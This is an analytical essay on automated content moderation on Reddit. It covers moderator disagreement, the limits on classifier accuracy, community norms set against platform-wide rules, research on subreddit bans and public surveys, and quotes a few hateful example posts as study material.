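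Votes are also a poor measure of what a community permits. An early joke under a popular post may get hundreds of upvotes, while a careful answer posted the next day gets two. A model trained on the votes would learn to score the joke higher. A low score also doesn't mean that a comment breaks a rule, since every comment in this test had stayed up.

### Choosing whose judgements count

Researchers can also ask people directly what is toxic to their group. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Jewish people, Mexicans and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated whether each post would be toxic to the group. Their labels differed on 27.5% of posts. When they differed, it was usually the outsiders who called the post toxic, but for posts about Asian people it was usually the members. Some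 of this disagreement would arise between any two sets of three people, because members of the same group also disagreed with each other a good deal.

Perspective matched the members' labels on 58.6% of the test posts. About 40% of the posts in the dataset were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have done about as well. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 69.7%.

The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama model on different sets of labels. It reached 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels, 74.9% on the majority vote of both groups, and 75.2% on members' labels alone. With 669 test posts, the last two results differ by about two posts. These results give some reason to include members' labels but almost no reason to exclude outsiders' labels.

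A language model wrote all the original posts, and another wrote the conversations around most of them. The annotators represented demographic groups rather than the members of any particular forum.

Jury learning lets the person using a model choose whose judgements it follows. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The user specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The software repeatedly draws juries of annotators who fit that description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

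The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and they changed 14% of the model's decisions. The new model's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary model that gives one answer for everybody.

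A jury can include only people whose ratings are in the data. If the annotators were strangers to the community who judged toxicity in general, no choice of jurors will produce the rules of r/AskHistorians. But a forum could collect ratings from its own members and moderators, and then decide how many seats to give each group.

### Disagreement between moderators

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, many of them political or controversial. They report that one in seven cases was disputed, meaning that one moderator, human or bot, approved a comment or post and another removed it.

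The underlying figure, 13.54%, is a share of actions, not cases. A disputed case involves at least two actions, so the 578,251 disputed actions cover at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million cases in the logs, or about 8%.

Most disputes were between people and software. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a human acted last, usually to restore something that the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment from someone who called himself a "europoor" and joked about his body fat, because the word was on a list meant to catch racism. Only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human. (The paper also says that 54% of disputed cases involved only humans, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. It may be the share of actions that humans took.)

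Human moderators therefore openly contradicted each other in fewer than 1% of cases. They may have disagreed on more, since a second moderator seldom looks at a decision. When researchers asked pairs of moderators to judge the same comments, the pairs disagreed on 13% in one study and 23% in another. Most disagreement never appears in a log, and a model trained on the log learns the decision of whichever moderator happened to be on duty.

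Moderators also act on information that isn't in the comment. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. A harmless comment in such a thread can become an example of a violation, even though the same words elsewhere would count as acceptable behaviour.

Violations that moderators miss cause a different problem. Park, Seering and Bernstein estimate that moderators leave most violations up, and that they leave misogyny up more often than other bigotry. A model trained on those decisions may learn to leave misogyny up, even in a subreddit whose rules forbid it.

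### The highest score a model could reach

Suppose each test label comes from one moderator, and a model always predicts what most of the team would decide. A model that doesn't know which moderator made each decision can't do better than this, but it will still be marked wrong whenever that moderator disagreed with the majority.

Let *d* be the share of comments on which two randomly chosen moderators disagree. If all comments are equally contentious, the share *e* of moderators in the minority satisfies

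2*e*(1 − *e*) = *d*

and the highest possible accuracy is 1 − *e*. If moderators instead agree completely on most comments and split evenly on the others, the highest possible accuracy is 1 − *d*. Other patterns fall in between.

| Disagreement between two moderators | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 13% | 87% to 93% |
| 23% | 77% to 87% |

The small models' score of 91% in r/changemyview is already within the first range, so a higher score there might not mean better moderation. Mistral's average of 78% is near the bottom of the second range. These comparisons are rough, because half the comments in the models' tests had been removed and the proportion of difficult comments may have differed.

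Scoring a model against majority labels can hide this limit. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.95 against the majority's labels but 0.73 once the researchers took the other annotators' labels into account.

Missing information lowers the limit further. If 40% of removals depended on something outside the text, and those comments otherwise looked like ordinary ones, a model that read only the text could get at most

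1 − 0.40 / 2 = 80%

on a test with equal numbers of removed and kept comments, even if moderators never disagreed. Giving the model the thread or the author's history could raise this limit. It wouldn't remove the limit that comes from disagreement, which calls for several moderators to judge each test comment.

Missed violations probably lower the limit by only a few points, as they do in PluRule. But some flags that researchers count as errors may be correct. In r/changemyview, members award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, and a rule forbids misusing it. The small models flagged several joking deltas that moderators had left up. Zhan and colleagues found nearly identical comments among those that moderators had removed, and concluded that the models were right.

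Human disagreement may not be the main obstacle for general-purpose models. Alipour and colleagues gave six of them a subreddit's rules and a comment without its thread. The best, a Llama model, had a macro F1 of 0.51 on cases where humans had contradicted each other, about the same as guessing. It reached only 0.61 on undisputed human decisions.

Community norms also change over time. SLM-Mod, MoMoE, VASTU and the tables of phrases all rely on comments from 2016 and early 2017, and their tests use comments from the same period. In the table for r/Games, "Trump" has a score of 1.00, which reflects what moderators removed around the 2016 election. The subreddit's moderators may judge such comments differently now, but a model trained on those removals would keep enforcing the old norm until somebody retrained it.

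## Should a moderation model follow community norms at all?

A model that matched a community's decisions perfectly would also match the bad ones. In 2015, r/fatpeoplehate, a subreddit for ridiculing photos of overweight people, had over 150,000 subscribers and a rule against "fat sympathy". A model that followed its norms would have left the ridicule up and removed a comment asking people to be kinder.

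Some people would accept such cases so that communities can govern themselves. Others would bar certain harms everywhere, whatever a community wants. Researchers also need a single definition of toxicity to compare communities or years.

### Letting communities decide

A forum's members lose the comments a moderation model wrongly removes, and they read the abuse it misses. Anyone who dislikes the rules can join another forum or start one. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) summarises the legal scholar Grimmelmann's argument that this lets people "agree to disagree". Under a single standard, the regulars of r/RoastMe and the people who would hate it would have to follow the same rule about insults.

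Jurgens and colleagues add the practical argument that software that ignores a community's norms removes acceptable comments and loses members' trust. People are also more likely to obey rules if they consider the authority behind them legitimate, so a model should be able to explain why a comment broke a rule. Koshy and colleagues cite a study in which reminders of a subreddit's rules were associated with a 10% rise in compliance among first-time commenters. The finding is a good reason to make rules visible, but it doesn't show that it matters who wrote them.

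The argument from consent also depends on moderators' decisions reflecting what members want. To test whether they do, Koshy and colleagues asked the moderators of 20 large subreddits for access to their private records. Only r/changemyview agreed. The researchers then surveyed 798 of its members, who rated the subreddit's five rules and judged comments reported for breaking them.

Members generally supported the rules. Average support ranged from 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5, and was lowest for the rule against accusing others of arguing in bad faith. But members' views on particular comments correlated only weakly to moderately with moderators' decisions, from 0.15 to 0.45 depending on the rule. The correlation was lowest for the rule that direct replies must challenge the original poster's opinion. Members expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under that rule, but moderators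 had removed 80%.

Part of the mismatch between members and moderators is probably ordinary inconsistency. When four moderators judged a small set of old comments that members also judged, the members disagreed with the original decisions 30% of the time, and the moderators did so 26% of the time. Agreement would presumably have been higher on comments that nobody reported. But r/changemyview's moderators had already tried to stay in line with their members, so the mismatch may be larger in other subreddits.

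A model trained on removed comments learns to imitate moderators' decisions, and members of r/changemyview supported those decisions much less clearly than they supported the written rules. There is a stronger case that members consent to a model that applies the rules, but the rules leave a lot to interpretation. Showing members the rules and asking which comments broke them brought their answers only slightly closer to the moderators' decisions, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

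Members who are unhappy with their moderators usually can't vote them out. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, followed 316 subreddits that had been through a public conflict involving moderators. The rules changed in 10% of the roughly five-week periods they studied, and the moderation team changed in 31%. Changes were more common when members complained more about the moderators, though the complaints may have either prompted the changes or been a response to unpopular ones. Changes had little or no relation to how many active members left, so there is little sign that leaving improves a forum, although those who leave may find a better one.

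### Barring some harms everywhere

r/RoastMe and r/fatpeoplehate both welcomed insults about people's bodies. A toxicity model would flag the insults in both, and a model that followed community norms would permit them in both. But the person in an r/RoastMe photo has asked for the insults, while r/fatpeoplehate's members ridiculed people who had not. The members' agreement among themselves can't stand in for the consent of the person in the picture.

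Norms can also harm people inside a community. Jurgens and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argued in 1990 that when a dominant group governs a public space, its norms about participation perpetuate inequality. In the simulations, for example, mostly male moderation teams reduced toxicity less for women than for men.

Asking a community's members about a norm may understate the objections to it, because the people who object most may have left. Suppose 70 of a forum's 100 members enjoy crude jokes about women and 30 dislike them. If 20 of the 30 objectors leave, support for the jokes rises from 70% to 87.5% (70 of 80), although nobody has changed their mind. A model trained on the remaining members' judgments would learn a stronger norm in favor of the jokes than one trained before the objectors left.

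Critics of a common minimum often say it just moves hateful people around. Researchers had a chance to check this after 2015, when Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate and a subreddit devoted to racist abuse of Black people but didn't ban their users. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, matched each regular user of the two subreddits with a similar user who had posted in related ones. They used software to find words characteristic of the banned subreddits, then kept those that people used mostly as hate speech.

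Before the bans, users of the two subreddits wrote these words more often than the matched users did. Afterwards, the difference shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate's users and by 81% for the racist subreddit's. They were also more likely than the matched users to stop posting. For example, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's users became inactive, compared with 10% of the matched group.

These falls probably overstate how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the 2017 study counted comments in the banned subreddits. If someone writes half their words in a hateful subreddit, where 1.8% are hate words, and half elsewhere, where 0.2% are, their overall rate is 1.0%. When the subreddit closes, their rate falls by 80%, to 0.2%, even if they keep writing elsewhere exactly as before.

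Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem when they studied the roughly 2,000 subreddits that Reddit banned in June 2020. They left out all comments in the banned subreddits and found that the affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs elsewhere. The drop remained when they compared these users with others in the same discussions, so people moving to politer places doesn't fully explain it. The most active users of the banned subreddits also stayed on Reddit and commented about 10% more than before.

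A fall of 20% is much smaller than 80% or 90%, but it is better evidence that closing hateful communities changes how their members write. It also fits another 2017 result, which the counting problem doesn't affect. Many of r/fatpeoplehate's users became more active in other subreddits, including r/RoastMe, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant rise in hate words in those subreddits, either from the newcomers or from existing members. They suggest that the receiving subreddits' norms and moderators may have restrained the newcomers. If so, the ban worked partly because other communities enforced their norms.

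Neither study tested a model that applies a minimum standard to individual comments. Reddit closed whole communities, which also broke up the audiences that had rewarded the abuse. Removing the worst comments and leaving the community open might have a different effect.

### What the public would remove

A common minimum would be easier to justify if most people agreed on it. For *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed invented social media posts to 2,622 people in the United States and Germany in 2019 and asked what should happen to each post. The posts attacked women, Muslim immigrants, or people on the political left or right, and ranged from mild generalisations to calls for killing.

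American respondents wanted the platform to do nothing about 47% of the posts, and German respondents 37%. For posts in the most violent category, 84% of American and 90% of German responses favoured some penalty. Respondents agreed much less about posts just below that level. About 60% found "Women should be punched in the face" very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52% wanted it deleted.

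In a University of Mannheim press release, Munzert says there is no social consensus on which to base generally accepted decisions. This seems right for most of the posts but too strong for calls to kill people. Munzert and colleagues also doubt that moderation can be automated well, since human judgments are too inconsistent to be a good standard for a model to match.

Who wrote a post, and to whom, made little difference to the answers. This doesn't settle whether moderation should be tailored to context, because the posts looked like ordinary social media messages and didn't come from any particular community. The study therefore can't show whether people would accept harsher language in a place like r/RoastMe.

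Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, asked 13,475 people in ten countries about a single post that said a group should be punished and called its members "filthy animals". Of these people, 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author, and 7% wanted it to do nothing. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56% in the US to 82% in France. In the US, it fell to 48% when the post attacked someone for their gender.

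So majorities in all ten countries support barring at least some extreme hate speech, though the US majority is fairly thin. These surveys don't show support for removing everything that a toxicity model flags. Although the researchers wrote the posts to be hateful, many respondents still chose to leave the milder ones alone.

### One definition for research

Chandrasekharan and colleagues needed a shared definition of abuse to study Reddit's 2015 bans. The norms of r/fatpeoplehate allowed its insults, so counting norm violations would have shown little wrong there before the ban. The researchers could test whether the abuse had spread to other subreddits only by looking for the same words everywhere.

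Theocharis and colleagues showed people in each country in their study the same post in translation. If they had chosen a typical hateful post from each country instead, nobody could tell whether the French were stricter than the Americans or had seen a worse post.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose that each month, 10 comments on a forum contain personal attacks and another 30 contain only friendly swearing. If the moderators, who already ban attacks, also ban swearing, monthly violations rise from 10 to 40 even though people are writing as before. A researcher who measured behaviour by the forum's rules would report that it had become four times worse.

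A shared definition still involves choices that people can dispute. Chandrasekharan and colleagues started from a European definition of hate speech that covers race, religion and similar grounds but doesn't mention weight. They chose to count abuse of fat people as well. A shared measure can also be wrong in a consistent way. If it misclassifies posts written in a dialect, it will do so in every community and every year, so the results for those posts will be comparable but still wrong.

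Researchers need to compare communities, but that doesn't determine what moderators should remove. Researchers can count insults in r/RoastMe with the same tool they use everywhere else, and r/RoastMe can still allow those insults. Measurement and moderation conflict only when someone uses a score designed for measurement to delete everything above a threshold.

### Dividing the decision into layers

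Some large platforms already combine common rules with local ones, which Reddit's *Transparency Report 2021* calls a layered approach. In the first half of 2023, moderators removed 1.96% of all content on Reddit and the company removed 1.85%, according to Reddit's *Transparency Report* for that period.

National law also affects what platforms show. If a post breaks a country's law but not Reddit's policy, Reddit may block it in that country alone. Facebook and Instagram do the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* counts over 27 million such restrictions in the second half of 2025, and notes that some countries oblige the company to block content automatically.

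Finally, users can filter what they see. The social network Bluesky lets people subscribe to labelling services run by others and choose whether to hide posts with a particular label, put them behind a warning, or show them normally. Reddit users can block people and mute subreddits.

A person sees a post only if the law, the platform, the community and their own filter all allow it, so none of these can restore a post that another has removed.

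Suppose a Muslim woman posts her photo in r/RoastMe with the required sign. One person comments, "Nice headscarf. Does your sofa know you took its cover?" Another writes, "Muslims should be deported." The table shows what would probably happen to each comment, and to the headscarf joke if a stranger made it in r/santamonica.

| Layer | The joke in r/RoastMe | The joke in r/santamonica | "Muslims should be deported" in r/RoastMe |
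|---|---|---|---|
| US law | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reddit's policy | Allowed, as it mocks her scarf and not Muslims | Allowed | Removed as hatred based on religion |
| Community rules | Allowed, as she asked for insults | Removed as disrespectful | No longer matters |
| A reader's filter | Hidden from people who choose to avoid such jokes | No longer matters | No longer matters |

The woman's sign shows that she consents to jokes about herself, but she can't consent on behalf of other Muslims. The platform therefore has a good reason to overrule r/RoastMe on the comment about deportation, even if every member wanted to keep it.

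Each layer needs a different kind of model. The company needs one that applies the same policy everywhere, while moderators need one that can use their subreddit's rules. A general toxicity model might work best as a filter that readers can turn on. It would still hide insults that the target had invited, but only from readers who had chosen not to see insults.

Filters that act on what people write carry a different risk, because users might exploit the feedback. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) describes workshops about an imagined phone keyboard that warns people before they send something toxic. A concern raised in the workshops was that some people would use the warnings to find hateful wording that avoids detection, or would make a game of getting high toxicity scores.

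### Disputes that layers move elsewhere

Layered moderation, in which communities add their own rules to platform-wide ones, settles many disputes about taste. r/AskHistorians can ban jokes while r/RoastMe is built around them, and neither has to persuade the other. This works less well when one side thinks a comment harms people who never joined the community.

Whoever sets the common minimum then has to settle that dispute, and on Reddit that is the company. According to Di Lizia and Shevchenko, Reddit generally tolerated racist subreddits that didn't break the law or call for violence. It changed its policy in June 2020, during the George Floyd protests, after moderators of some of the largest subreddits demanded action. Neither the members of the banned subreddits nor the people they abused had a vote on the new policy, although Reddit likens its system to a democracy. Staff still revise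 the common rules. *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, posted by ailewu for the company's policy team, announces some of these changes.

Jurgens and colleagues recommend that platform administrators, policymakers, moderators and users work out such questions together, but they don't say who should prevail when these groups disagree. A public vote wouldn't remove Fraser's worry, because a dominant group can write the rules for a whole platform as well as for one forum. For example, the comment about deportation was one of the posts that Munzert and colleagues tested, and respondents mostly chose no penalty for posts in its category. American respondents were also more tolerant of hateful posts from their own political side.

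With layers, moderators make the decisions within a community, and members typically didn't elect them. A filter lets each reader decide what she sees, but that is little help if a post contains her home address, because other people can still see it.

A platform's minimum also applies only on that platform. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from the banned subreddit r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site where successors to the banned subreddits continued the abuse. They think the bans worked for Reddit but probably didn't make the internet as a whole any less hateful.
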